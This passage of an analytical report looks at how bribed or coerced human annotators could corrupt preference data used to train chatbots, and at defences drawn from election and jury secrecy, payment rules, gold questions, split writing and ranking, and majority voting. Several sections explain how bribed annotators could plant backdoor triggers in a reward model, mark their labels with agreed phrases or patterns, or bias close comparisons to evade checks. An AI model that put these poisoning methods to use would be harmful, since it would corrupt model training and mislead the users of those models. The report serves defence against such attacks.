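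1. The registrar checks the voter's identity and gives her a secret random string, called a credential. It publishes a list of voters' names, with an encrypted copy of each person's credential.
2. To vote, she encrypts her choice and her credential and posts both on a public board through a channel that hides who sent them. She adds a mathematical proof that her choice is one of the listed candidates, without showing which.
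3. If someone threatens her, she makes up another random string and tells him it is her credential. He can vote with it, or watch her do so. She votes with the real one when he has gone.
4. After voting closes, the counting officials discard ballots with faulty proofs and keep only one ballot for each credential. They can test whether two encrypted credentials match without decrypting either.
5. They shuffle and re-encrypt the remaining ballots and the list of credentials, so that nobody can trace a ballot back to the board or a credential back to a name.
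6. They discard every ballot whose credential is not on the list, then decrypt and count the rest.

The coercer can see how many ballots the officials threw out for having false credentials, but not which ones. This protects the voter as long as there are some false ballots from other people too, and the officials can add some themselves.

The system depends on several assumptions. The voter has to receive her credential, for instance by post or in person, without the coercer intercepting it, and he must not be able to obtain the registration letter later. The registrar and most of the counting officials have to be honest. The voter needs an anonymous channel, because a coercer who could see that she had posted a ballot could punish her for voting at all. The coercer also must not be watching her all the time.

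A vendor that signs people up online would struggle to guarantee that registration is protected, since an attacker could be sitting beside a new annotator when her login details arrive. The anonymous channel matters less, because annotators send their labels to a private server and the attacker has no public board to study.

The full system would also be slow because the officials' work grows with the square of the number of voters. For this reason, Juels and colleagues considered it practical only for small elections. If each of the 42,500 comparisons that Rando and Tramèr used were a ballot, checking every pair for duplicates would take about 900 million tests. A vendor could still borrow the main idea of letting a threatened person hand over something that looks like real access but has no effect.

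### What an annotator could use as a receipt

The simplest receipt is a video. An annotator at home can film his screen as he clicks, or share it on a call while the briber watches. A page that lists an annotator's past answers would also work as a receipt, because he could show the briber a week's work in a minute. Vendors can remove such pages, but that makes it harder for annotators to learn from their mistakes or dispute a bad rating.

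Prompts can also become receipts if the developer publishes the data. Write-in votes, where a voter may enter any name, have the same problem. Juels and colleagues left write-ins out of their system because a coercer can tell each voter to write in a different random string, then look for the strings in the published results. He learns who obeyed and also wastes their votes, since no candidate has such a name.

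A briber could give an annotator an odd phrase to include in a prompt about the briber's company. When the dataset is published, he could search for the phrase and see which answer she chose. He wouldn't need to know her annotator code or watch her work. This attack is more useful to a briber than a write-in is to a vote buyer, because the label still counts.

An annotator can identify herself to a briber through her choices alone. The two can agree beforehand on how she will answer ten unimportant comparisons. If the dataset groups labels by annotator, the briber can look for that pattern, learn which annotator code is hers, and check all her other labels. Ten choices between two answers allow 1,024 patterns, and ten ratings on an eight-point scale of preference strength, which Anthropic once used, allow more than a billion. Many pairs of answers are nearly identical, so the agreed choices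 needn't look strange.

### Paying for the finished model

A briber can also pay without receipts, based on how the finished model behaves. Pieters and Jonker, in *Vote buying revisited*, point out that removing receipts prevents voters from proving how they voted but does not prevent vote buying. In one of their examples, a candidate promises a theme park to the district that gives him the highest share of its votes, which he can identify from the published totals alone.

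Anyone can question a released chatbot, so a company that had bribed labellers could ask it for a recommendation 1,000 times before an update and 1,000 times after. If the company's product came up in 50 per cent of answers before and 60 per cent after, the rise would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But the company couldn't tell whether its bribes had caused the rise, because the developer would have changed many other things in the same update.

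Paying for results also gives each annotator a reason to shirk. Suppose a briber has promised money to 15 of 300 annotators if the model changes. Together they supply 5 per cent of the labels. If one of them labels honestly, the corrupt share falls only to about 4.7 per cent, and he will probably still be paid if the others do their part. All 15 can reason this way. They also have to wait months for money from a stranger they can't sue.

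Some bribers may accept some cheating. Pieters and Jonker describe a buyer who is 70 per cent sure that each person will comply, so if he buys many votes, he can expect to get about 70 per cent of them. At that rate, a briber who needed ten obedient annotators would have to pay 14 or 15. If each approach carried a 5 per cent chance of someone reporting him, as in the earlier examples, approaching 15 people instead of ten would raise his overall risk from about 40 to 54 per cent. Taking away receipts therefore makes bribery more expensive and riskier, even when it doesn't prevent it.

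Pieters and Jonker also advise against publishing election results for smaller areas than necessary, since detailed results help someone who is buying a group of votes. A developer that published the average judgments of its six Amharic-speaking annotators on political questions would likewise let a briber see whether paying all six had worked. He could see this before the model was released, and without having to separate the effect of his bribes from that of other changes in training.

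### Changing a label in secret

Annotators could make a video of their labeling useless as proof by changing their labels afterwards. Estonia relies on a similar method for internet voting. Voters can vote again online, and a paper vote cancels any vote they cast online. Voters need no extra equipment, and Krips and Willemson, in *On practical aspects of coercion-resistant remote voting systems*, consider the method easy for them to understand.

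A vendor could let annotators revise or withdraw labels until the batch goes to the developer, without showing the change on any screen an outsider might ask to see. A bribed annotator could then film herself choosing the answer the briber wants, collect the money, and restore her honest choice later. A briber who knew this would have less reason to pay for videos. Annotators could also correct ordinary mistakes.

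The coercer's best way to defeat re-voting is to stay with the voter until the deadline. Estonia therefore closes internet voting two hours before the polling stations close on the last day of advance voting, which gives the voter time to reach one and vote again. This doesn't help voters who live far from a polling station. Someone who has a voter's login can also use re-voting to overwrite her honest vote, and an attacker with an annotator's password could do the same to her labels.

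A developer has more freedom than Estonia because it can discard some labels at any time before training, while an election must produce a result on the day. An annotator who was watched all week could call the vendor two weeks later and ask it to discard that week's labels. The vendor would need to confirm the caller's identity, because an attacker might impersonate honest annotators to get their work deleted. Relabelling does not help with annotators who are willing to do what the briber wants.

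### A hidden distress signal

A distress signal would be closer to a fake credential. The vendor would give each annotator two PINs. If she entered the second, the site would look and behave as usual, but the vendor would set aside all labels from that session. A coercer could stand behind her as she used the second PIN, or take it and do the work himself, without affecting the model.

Small details could give the signal away. The vendor would have to pay her for the session at the normal rate and keep sending the usual quality scores, or the coercer might notice. If the developer later published the dataset, the coercer could see that her work was missing. But developers discard many labels for ordinary reasons, so missing work wouldn't prove that she had signalled.

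A coercer who has read about the second PIN may demand both. In Juels and colleagues' system, any made-up string works as a fake credential, so the voter can't run out of them. A vendor could copy this by treating every wrong PIN as a distress signal, but an annotator who mistyped hers would then lose a day's work without knowing it.

People also find fake votes confusing. Krips and Willemson describe a 2018 test of CIVIS, a voting system from the same family, in which more than 90 per cent of participants didn't understand what the fake votes were for. They were also uncomfortable because they couldn't tell whether they had cast a real vote. A vendor could train annotators and let them practise, which is hard to do with a whole electorate. But people under threat make mistakes, and an annotator who had practised the signal a year earlier might not remember the PIN.

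An annotator who isn't in danger could also use the second PIN to earn money by clicking at random, if the vendor pays for distress sessions and ignores the answers. The vendor would therefore have to pay someone to follow up each distress signal well, without the coercer noticing. Sama's moderators said that the company at first accused them of inventing threats. Annotators who expected the same treatment wouldn't use the signal, however well the software hid it.

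### Supervised rooms

An office where annotators leave their phones at the door is the closest equivalent to a polling booth. They can't film their screens or share them with anyone outside, and no relative or armed stranger can stand behind them while they work. If their passwords work only in that building, an attacker gains nothing by obtaining one.

Even a voting booth no longer guarantees secrecy because, as Krips and Willemson note, the technology for recording inside one is now easy to get. The worker whom colleagues caught at the TaskUs office in Indore was using her own phone. A vendor that searched people thoroughly to stop a few would make the job unpleasant for everyone.

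Offices also cost far more than home working, and they shut out annotators who live in places without one or who look after children. A specialist who labels for two hours a week is unlikely to commute. Bringing annotators together at one address also removes some of the protection that anonymity gives, because an attacker can wait outside and a bribed worker can get to know his colleagues.

A voting booth works because even people inside the polling station can't see the ballot being marked. If supervisors walk behind the desks or watch copies of the screens, they can pressure the annotators themselves or take bribes to do so. A labeling room set up like a polling station would have guards at the entrance and nobody watching the annotators' screens.

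### Withholding or delaying the data

If a developer never publishes its preference data, outsiders can't search it for prompts or match patterns in it. Most commercial developers already keep this data private, so they would lose nothing. Outside researchers, however, would lose the means to study how annotators disagree or to look for signs of tampering. Even if the data is withheld, a briber can still ask for videos or pay for results.

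Publishing a random half of the comparisons would help little. A briber who gave an annotator 20 phrases could expect to find about ten of them, and the chance that none would appear is about one in a million. Rewording the prompts works better, as long as it removes the odd details along with the odd words. The developer could also publish the prompts and answers without the choices. The briber then couldn't check what the annotator chose, but the data would be useless for training a reward model.

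Delaying the release of annotators' choices is a compromise between publishing them immediately and withholding them, and it protects better against bribery than against coercion. If the dataset appears two years after the work, a bribed annotator has to wait two years for money that depends on it, and most people would ask for payment sooner or refuse. But an armed group that has an annotator's home address can wait for the data and punish him then. A developer that releases data on a violent conflict may therefore need to leave out the choices permanently.

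### Chile's secret ballot

Good field evidence shows that hiding people's choices reduces the power of those who could punish them. In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2008) studied Chile, which introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. Until then, each party issued its own ballot papers, and a voter had to ask for the one he wanted. Landowners went to the polls with their workers. Permanent farm workers, called inquilinos, usually lived better on the estate than they could elsewhere, so a landowner could control their votes by threatening to expel them. The reform replaced the party papers with a single official ballot that listed every party.

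Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. The right-wing parties, which the landowners supported, lost 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median and 16.2 points in those with fewer. The 14.1-point difference is a rough measure of the control that landowners lost. In the province of Colchagua, the right's share of the vote fell from 70.2 per cent to 22.5 per cent.

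In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between municipalities, a municipality where the ratio of inquilinos to voters was 14 points higher than elsewhere gave the right about 6 points more of its vote in 1957. By 1965 this link had disappeared. It had been equally strong in 1949, 1953 and 1957, so it was not already weakening before the reform.

The study doesn't show how any individual voted. Baland and Robinson knew how many inquilinos lived in each municipality but had to assume how many of them voted, though several different assumptions gave similar results. Other things also changed in these years. The Christian Democrats, founded in 1957, appealed to rural voters and may have won over some inquilinos who had supported the right willingly. Still, landowners seem to have paid for political control. In a follow-up paper, *The Political Value of Land*, Baland and Robinson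 (2012) argue that land was worth more when its owner could deliver his workers' votes. The blog post *Land and Politics* quotes their finding that land prices fell by about 26 per cent after the reform in areas where such ties were common.

After the reform, the landowners still knew all their workers by name and could find and expel them as easily as before. Hiding how the workers voted was apparently enough to let them vote freely. This suggests that a developer should put at least as much effort into hiding annotators' labels from outsiders as into hiding their names.

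The pressure in Chile also came from employers. Baland and Robinson argue that parties found it cheaper to buy votes from a landowner than from his workers one at a time, because the landowner could threaten to dismiss workers instead of paying each one what the vote was worth to that worker. Similarly, a briber might need to approach only one person at a vendor, a team leader who sees the annotators' labels and decides who gets more work. The team leader could say that the client prefers a certain kind of answer, and the annotators would comply without knowing that anyone had taken a bribe. A vendor can make this harder by ensuring that the people who see labels don't control anyone's pay or hours.

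### Anonymous juries

An anonymous jury works the other way round, hiding the jurors' names and announcing their verdict in public. Mangat (2018), in *A Jury of Your [Redacted]*, dates the first fully anonymous jury in an American federal court to 1977. Courts have since used anonymous juries in trials for organised crime, terrorism and political corruption. Some courts withhold only the jurors' names, while others also withhold addresses, jobs and the names of spouses. In some cases the defendant's lawyers know who the jurors are but may not tell the defendant. One court kept the names from the public for only seven days after the verdict, and another refused to release them at all.

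Lawyers who favour anonymous juries say that anonymity protects jurors from pressure. Wertheim (1986), in *Anonymous Juries*, considers it sometimes necessary to prevent intimidation and the fear of retaliation. *Nameless Justice* (1996) argues that it should be routine because jurors who are less afraid will deliberate better. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is based on a count of threats or bribes with and without anonymity. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because judges order anonymous juries in the cases where they expect trouble.

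Mangat cites one experiment with mock juries, in which anonymous jurors returned about 15 per cent more guilty verdicts than jurors whose names were known. This suggests that anonymity can change decisions by itself, perhaps because people feel safer or less responsible for what they decide, though the experiment didn't measure whether anonymity protects people from pressure. Anonymous annotators might also judge differently from named ones, so a developer that introduced anonymity halfway through a project would do well to compare the labels from before and after.

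Mangat proposes that anonymous jurors give reasons for their verdicts, to keep them accountable. A developer could ask annotators for reasons too, and a bribed annotator might find it hard to explain a bad choice. But reasons are free text, so a briber could use them to recognise the annotator's work, just as he could use a prompt. The developer would therefore have to keep them out of anything it published.

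### Checking labels without exposing them

The main difference from an election is that a developer may look at individual labels. Electoral officials must not find out how a particular person voted, and after shuffling the ballots they can't remove a voter's ballot if they learn that someone paid her. A developer that uses pseudonyms can examine one annotator's labels and delete them, even months later. Annotators' choices therefore need to be secret from outsiders and most of the vendor's staff, but not from everyone.

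Electronic voting is difficult largely because it has to convince the public that the count is honest. Jonker and colleagues explain that perfect privacy would reveal nothing, and people can't check a result without some information about the votes. A developer that hires annotators to apply its own standards doesn't have to convince anyone outside, so it can keep the labels private. If it claims that a representative group of citizens decided how the model should behave, the public has a reason to ask for proof that it counted the citizens' choices honestly. The developer then has the same problem as an electoral authority, since anything it publishes as proof could also help a briber.

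Annotators also make far more choices than voters do. Someone who has made 1,000 comparisons can obey a briber in 50 of them and label honestly in the rest, which a voter with one ballot can't do. A briber who sees a video of a few comparisons learns little about the others. But the developer can examine all 1,000 labels, and a consistent preference for one company is easier to notice there than in a single vote.

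## Whether payment rules can keep annotators honest

Instead of searching labels for signs of bribery, a developer could try to set annotators' pay so that they earn more by labelling honestly. It can't simply pay for correct answers, because it usually hires annotators to find out which answer people prefer.

### Paying people for matching reports

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that don't need a correct answer to check reports against. Each person's pay depends on how her report compares with somebody else's. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits the method to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who introduced it in 2005.

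*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) illustrates a payment rule for honest reviews with the example of a plumber. Alice hires Bob, and a review site asks her whether he did good work. Good plumbers satisfy 90 per cent of customers and bad ones satisfy 15 per cent. Alice starts out 80 per cent sure that Bob is good. The site compares her review with another customer's and pays her $1.54 if both say "good", $2.62 if both say "bad", and nothing if they differ.

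If Bob does good work, Alice becomes 96 per cent sure that he is a good plumber and puts the chance that another customer is satisfied at 87 per cent. She can then expect 0.87 × $1.54, or $1.34, for saying "good", but only 0.13 × $2.62, or $0.34, for saying "bad". If he does bad work, she puts the chance that another customer is satisfied at 39 per cent and can expect more for saying "bad".

| What Alice saw | Expected pay for "good" | Expected pay for "bad" |
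|---|---|---|
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Either way, Alice expects to earn $1 more by telling the truth, if the other customer is honest. The rule works because her own experience changes what she expects other people to say.

An annotator who chooses between two answers is in a similar position, and Jurca and Faltings suggest using such rules for people who label training data. But if someone offers her more than about $1 to lie about one comparison, lying pays better than honesty. The designer can make honesty pay better by a wider margin to cover outside offers, but the payments grow in proportion. To withstand a bribe of $10, the site would have to pay $15.40 for a matching "good" and $26.20 for a matching "bad".

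This favours the briber, because he pays only for the labels he wants, while the developer must pay the higher rate on all of them. Suppose the plumber's probabilities applied to the 42,500 comparisons Rando and Tramèr used. With a $1 margin, an honest report earns about $1.40 on average, so the developer would pay about $60,000. A $10 margin would cost about $600,000, more than the smaller contract Lambert describes. A briber who wanted 5 per cent of the labels could exceed the $10 margin on each of them for a little over $21,000 in total.

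Jurca and Faltings found that comparing each report with several others lowers the cost, but then more people have to judge each pair of answers. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) presents a payment rule for pairwise comparisons that calculates a bonus and a penalty from three reports. Its tests used people's rankings of sushi and data from the music site Last.fm. In both cases many people had opinions about the same items, whereas a pair of chatbot answers may go to a single annotator.

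A rule that pays annotators for agreeing can also penalize differences in taste. Two customers of the same plumber are judging the same work, but two annotators may sincerely want different answers to a political question. The one with the minority view would earn less by answering honestly, and she might start guessing what the majority thinks. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) points out that a rule should pay people with opposite tastes for disagreeing. The developer would first need enough of their answers to learn how their tastes are related.

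### When annotators coordinate

Alice and the other customers can earn more by agreeing on what to say than by reporting honestly. If everyone says "good" regardless of how the work turned out, each is guaranteed $1.54, compared with the $1.34 that an honest customer expects after good work. If everyone says "bad", each earns $2.62. Nobody gains by breaking the agreement, because a review that differs from the others earns nothing.

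The ESP Game, an online game for labelling pictures, had the same weakness. It showed two strangers the same picture and gave them points when they typed the same word. Jurca and Faltings note that players could have agreed in advance, perhaps through a popular blog, to type "a" or "the" for every picture.

A briber doesn't have to recruit everyone to benefit from this. In the plumber example, suppose Bob pays some customers to always say "good". Once they make up about 39 per cent of the people Alice might be compared with, she earns more by saying "good" even after bad work. If she knows this, the review site's payments give her a reason to lie without a bribe from Bob.

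Jurca and Faltings' remedy for collusion needs at least four people reporting on the same thing. It pays well when all but one of the others agree with a report, and almost nothing when everybody agrees. Even the best plumber has an occasional bad day, so honest customers rating a plumber will sometimes disagree and earn the higher payment, while customers who have all agreed to give the same report never will.

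Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, use a different remedy, which they take from earlier work by Dasgupta and Ghosh. It compares two annotators on a task they share, then subtracts the agreement that would be expected from their habits on other tasks. If a and b are the shares of those other tasks on which each annotator chose the first answer, the bonus is

bonus = B × [match − ab − (1 − a)(1 − b)]

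Here match is 1 if the two annotators agree on the shared task and 0 if they don't, and B sets the size of the bonus. If honest annotators choose the first answer half the time and agree on 80 per cent of shared tasks, their average bonus is B × (0.8 − 0.25 − 0.25), or 0.3B. If both always click the first answer, they agree every time, but a and b are both 1, so the bonus is zero.

But if everyone reverses their honest choices, they agree as often as before and earn the same 0.3B. They could earn more by always choosing the longer answer. If the longer answer comes first half the time, a and b stay at one half while the annotators agree on every task, so the bonus rises to 0.5B. "Choose the longer answer" is also a simple instruction that a briber could give.

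Annotators can defeat any of these rules by sharing their answers before they submit. Jurca and Faltings prove that no rule can then make honest answers pay strictly more in every case. Once an annotator knows what the others will report, she knows what each answer will earn her, whichever of the two replies she prefers. Workers who discuss live tasks in WhatsApp groups can easily share answers.

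If everyone can join the scheme and members can pay one another, no payment rule can prevent collusion. The group works out which set of reports brings in the most money and shares the proceeds so that nobody has a reason to leave. An outside briber makes this easier by adding his own money. Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, add that nobody can reliably detect collusion by the whole workforce without some correct answers to check against. An automatic quality estimate based on agreement would give the colluders a perfect score.

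Collusion is easier to deter when fewer people take part. Jurca and Faltings simulated payment rules with five to 25 reports and colluders who couldn't pay each other. Deterring collusion added almost nothing to the cost while less than a third of the people colluded, but above that share the cost rose exponentially. Once more than half collude, no payment rule can guarantee that each colluder does best by being honest whatever the others do.

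A briber who takes over annotators' logins is roughly in the position of one person who controls several accounts. A suitable payment rule can make honesty pay best for that person even if he controls all the reports but one, but the payments can become impractically large. The result assumes that he wants to earn as much as possible from the accounts. A briber who wants a particular answer would accept lower pay as part of his costs.

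These results provide a formal argument for anonymity. Jurca and Faltings found workable rules only by restricting the coalition, for instance by assuming that some people stay out of it. They suggest that some would refuse on principle, some would never hear of the scheme, and some "cannot be contacted". A developer has little control over its annotators' principles, but it can make the annotators hard to contact. If outsiders can find fewer than a third of the people who judge a subject, the developer can resist collusion among those people much more cheaply.

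Anonymity helps less against schemes in which everyone tells the same lie. Jurca and Faltings point out that the organiser can arrange this with one public message, without learning who the participants are. He needs to identify them if he wants to give each a different instruction. Anonymity would therefore be a greater obstacle to a briber who wants one annotator to plant a trigger phrase and five others to leave it alone than to one who posts an offer on a worker forum.

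Peer prediction mostly concerns people who want more money for less work. *Buying Private Data without Verification* notes that this literature assumes people care only about what the scheme pays them, not about how others use their reports. An annotator with a political cause does not fit this assumption.

### Annotators who care about the finished model

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the opposite assumption. Their annotators receive no payment for particular answers and want the finished model to behave as they personally prefer. A training method is strategyproof if, whatever the other annotators report, each annotator does at least as well by reporting honestly as by lying. For annotator i, this means

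J_i(model trained on her honest reports) ≥ J_i(model trained on any false reports)

where J_i measures how much she likes the model's behaviour on average.

Existing methods for combining the views of different annotators fail this test. In an example adapted from Kleine Buening and colleagues, with qualities invented here for illustration, one annotator cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 for each quality, and answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. If both annotators report honestly, A is worth 1 to them in total and B is worth 0.75, so the model learns to give A.

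Now suppose the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as the second likes it. Her reported value for A is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The reported total for A drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the model gives B. Her actual benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other annotator's drops from 0.5 to 0.

One strategic annotator can do far more damage than this in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that she can make one recent method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model, no matter how many honest annotators there are, by exaggerating her preference about a quality that nobody, including her, cares about.

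An annotator shows how strongly she prefers something by how consistently she chooses it across many similar pairs. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that standard training is nearly strategyproof when annotators are completely decisive, because they can lie about which answer they prefer but can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. Real annotators are less consistent, so they still have some room to exaggerate.

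Without further assumptions, any method that prevents all such manipulation (a strategyproof method) can do k times worse than the best possible model for k annotators. With 40 annotators, it might give them only a fortieth of the benefit they could have had. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s. As Kleine Buening and colleagues use it, the theorem implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two options. Following one annotator would also make bribery easier, because a briber would need to pay only that person.

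Kleine Buening and colleagues then relax the requirement so that lying may help an annotator a little. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate separately, from each annotator's choices, how much weight she gives to each feature of an answer, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
3. Choose the model that does best when the true weights are the least favourable ones within the margins of error.

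A median is hard for one annotator to manipulate. If five annotators give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. If the last one claims 100 instead of 5, the average rises from 3 to 22, but the median stays at 3. She can change the median only by claiming a weight below 3, which would move it further from what she wants.

Leaving out some smaller terms, the most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to

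κ × √(d / n)

where n is the number of comparisons she makes, d is the number of features, and κ is larger when her comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. Quadrupling n therefore halves the possible gain. The method also approaches the best possible model as the number of annotators grows, as long as each makes enough comparisons.

This is hard to achieve with a chatbot. A reward model may use a few thousand features, while each of 40 annotators sharing the 42,500 comparisons would make only about 1,060. The ratio of features to comparisons per annotator, d / n, is then above one, and the guarantee is very weak. The proof also assumes that an answer's value is a weighted sum of its features and that the developer can train a model with any combination of features. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave more complicated reward functions to future work.

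Even a perfectly strategyproof method would not stop bribery. It ensures that an annotator can't get a model she likes better by lying, but a bribe gives her something she values apart from the model. Suppose she is one of 300 annotators and her lies would change the model so slightly that she would pay only $2 to prevent it. A $3 bribe is then enough, if nothing else holds her back. The better a method limits each person's influence, the less she has to lose by selling hers. (It also leaves the briber with less to buy.)

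*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses peer prediction and strategyproof training as responses to annotators who may be "inattentive, strategic, ideologically motivated", or affected by how a platform selects them. An annotator bribed by an outsider fits none of these descriptions well. Dong and colleagues come closer when they distinguish workers who collude for profit, who may be won back with better pay, from workers who want to do harm, who respond little to incentives. A bribed annotator may want only money, but the developer would have to outbid a briber whose offer it can't see.

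### A bonus for passing gold questions

A developer can reward honesty more directly with gold questions, whose answers it already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract with base pay and a bonus. The annotator chooses how much effort to put in. The developer can't see this, so it estimates her effort from her answers to n gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

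Annotators respond to the test by doing just enough to pass. If the company adds gold questions but keeps the pass mark fixed, a careful annotator becomes almost certain to pass, so she can relax a little and still expect the bonus. Adding gold questions therefore improves testing more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest. The company's loss from being unable to see effort shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 cuts that loss by a little more than half.

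Liu and colleagues recommend gold questions that have clear answers and look like ordinary tasks. They find these by using an existing reward model to pick the comparisons it is most confident about. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model agreed with human annotators on more than 90 per cent of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Some gold questions were ordinary comparisons chosen in this way, and others contained an obvious instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared the accuracy of people who got every gold question right with that of people who missed at least one, using the remaining tasks. The difference was larger when the gold questions looked like ordinary comparisons. This is good evidence that well-disguised questions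 help identify careless workers, but nobody in the experiment had been offered money to lie.

The theory also assumes that an annotator puts the same effort into every task. That is reasonable for someone who is tired or clicking at random, because her mistakes will show up on gold questions too. But a bribed annotator can work carefully on everything except the briber's subject. She still earns the bonus, and her good record makes the developer more likely to trust her other labels, including the bribed ones.

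Suppose 1 per cent of comparisons concern the briber's company, and the honest choice already favours the company in half of those. If a developer draws 50 gold questions at random, the chance that a bribed annotator gets at least one wrong because of the bribe is about 22 per cent (1 − 0.995^50). One wrong answer in 50 would probably not cost her the bonus, because honest annotators also make mistakes.

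The developer could write extra gold questions about companies it thinks someone might want to promote. But a gold question has to have a clear answer, so a bribed annotator can answer the clear cases honestly and favour the company only when the two replies are close. Those labels help the briber less than blatant lies would, but gold questions can't catch them. She could do this more often on contested political subjects, where few comparisons have a clear answer.

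### What a bribe has to cover

A simple inequality shows how pay, checking and conscience combine. An annotator who cares about money will accept a bribe if

bribe > p × L + R

where p is the chance that the developer catches her, L is the income she would lose, and R is the amount it would take to overcome her reluctance.

In an example with invented figures, two annotators each expect six more months of work on a project. One earns $300 a month from it and the other earns $6,000. Each would need $100 to overcome her reluctance to take a bribe.

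| | Low-paid annotator | Well-paid annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Income at risk (L) | $1,800 | $36,000 |
| Smallest bribe if p is 5% | $190 | $1,900 |
| Smallest bribe if p is 50% | $1,000 | $18,100 |

At a 5 per cent chance of detection, bribing the low-paid annotator costs slightly less than the $200 that criminals allegedly paid for each photograph of a Coinbase customer's record. Bribing the well-paid annotator costs ten times as much, but $1,900 is still a small sum for a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products.

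Higher pay is therefore an expensive defence when detection is weak. Raising the pay of 40 annotators from $300 to $6,000 a month would cost the developer almost $1.4 million over six months, but the cost of bribing two of them would rise only from $380 to $3,800. If the chance of detection rose from 5 to 50 per cent, bribing two annotators would cost $2,000 at the lower pay and $36,200 at the higher pay. The effects of pay and detection multiply, so a developer gets much more from raising both than from raising either alone.

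An annotator may have less income at risk than her hourly rate suggests. A doctor who labels for two hours a week and can easily pick up an extra shift loses little if a vendor drops her, even at a high rate. A full-time annotator with no other job may lose much more. The income at risk also shrinks as a project nears its end, and may be almost nothing by the last week. A vendor could hold back a completion bonus until it has checked the labels, but honest annotators would then have to wait for money they had earned.

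Dismissing honest people by mistake also weakens the deterrent. If an annotator has a 4 per cent chance of losing her job when she is honest and a 5 per cent chance when she takes a bribe, the bribe adds only one percentage point to her risk. For the low-paid annotator, the expected loss from taking the bribe falls from $90 to $18. When Scale AI banned contractors by mistake, it gave their colleagues a reason to think that honesty offered limited protection.

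A developer could also pay annotators to report bribe offers. An annotator who took a bribe and kept quiet would give up the reward, so a $1,000 reward would raise the smallest acceptable bribe by about $1,000. For the low-paid annotator, it would rise from $190 to $1,190, and the developer would pay only when someone reported an offer. The developer would have to check the reports, since two friends could stage an offer and split the money. A briber with no proof of how an annotator labeled would also risk the annotator taking his money, labeling honestly and then reporting him.

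Coercion requires a different inequality. If an armed group threatens an annotator's family, she weighs that harm, and the chance that the group would carry it out, against her job and her conscience. No realistic bonus would outweigh the threat, and fear of dismissal would give her another reason to keep quiet. A developer could help more by promising that she will keep her income if she reports the threat, even if it has to take her off the topic the group wants to influence.

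## Limiting the damage one bought annotator can do

Some bribes and threats will succeed, because no developer can outbid every briber and gold questions miss an annotator who lies about only one subject. A developer can still arrange the work so that one dishonest annotator changes little, and can check for dishonest labels before training on them.

### One person writes, another ranks

In a footnote, Rando and Tramèr suggest that one annotator could choose the prompt and another rank the answers. Anthropic had not explored this because it got good results with one person doing both, and Rando and Tramèr did not test it either.

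Having different annotators write the prompts and rank the answers should work well against backdoors. If a bribed annotator writes a harmful prompt containing the secret trigger, an honest colleague ranks the answers and picks the safer one, so the reward model learns to prefer safe answers even when the trigger is present. If 5 per cent of annotators are bribed and the vendor assigns the ranking at random, only one in 20 of their prompts reaches a bribed ranker. Then 0.25 per cent of all comparisons would have both the trigger and a false label, and honest labels would outnumber false ones 19 to one among the triggered prompts. Bribing more writers wouldn't change that ratio. The briber would need to bribe about half of the rankers, or ensure that bribed annotators rank each other's prompts.

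The split doesn't stop a ranker who favours a company whenever it comes up, or who always picks the longer answer. A bribed writer can still choose the subjects, for example by writing dozens of prompts about the one feature on which the briber's product really is the best. Honest rankers would then prefer the answers that recommend it. A developer can prevent this by supplying the prompts itself.

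Splitting the work may also lower its quality. If the writer chats with the model, as in Anthropic's early project, a second person would have to read the whole conversation and guess what the writer wanted.

### Majority votes

A developer can also ask three randomly chosen annotators to judge each pair of answers, and keep the majority's choice. Suppose that a share p of the annotators is bought and that honest annotators always choose correctly. The briber then gets his way only if at least two of the three are bought, and the chance of that is

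3p² − 2p³

If a briber buys 5 per cent of the annotators, the bought annotators hold a majority on about 0.7 per cent of items. To control 5 per cent of items, the level at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared, the briber would have to buy about 13.5 per cent of the annotators. That means six people out of 40 instead of two, or about 270 out of 2,000 instead of 100.

But honest annotators often disagree, so they can't all be choosing correctly. Suppose instead that each is right 75 per cent of the time and that their mistakes are independent.

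| Annotators per item | Wrong result, all honest | Wrong result, one bought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 16% | 44% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% |

In a group of three, two honest annotators can outvote a bought one only if both are right, because a mistake by either gives the briber a majority. If each is right 75 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are right 56 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75).

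With three votes per item, each annotator also judges three times as many items. If 40 annotators share 42,500 comparisons and each comparison goes to one person, a bought annotator makes about 1,060 judgments and produces about 800 more wrong labels than an honest person would. With three votes, he makes about 3,190 judgments, and each raises the chance of a wrong result by 28 percentage points, which adds about 900 wrong labels. Voting improves the dataset as a whole by correcting many honest mistakes, but the bought annotator does slightly more damage than he would without it.

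If honest annotators are right 95 per cent of the time, a bought annotator adds about 1,000 wrong labels without voting and about 290 with it. Voting stops reducing the damage when honest accuracy falls to about 79 per cent, so it protects clear questions much better than close ones. A company that wants a small advantage can exploit this by telling its annotators to lie only when the two answers are about equally good.

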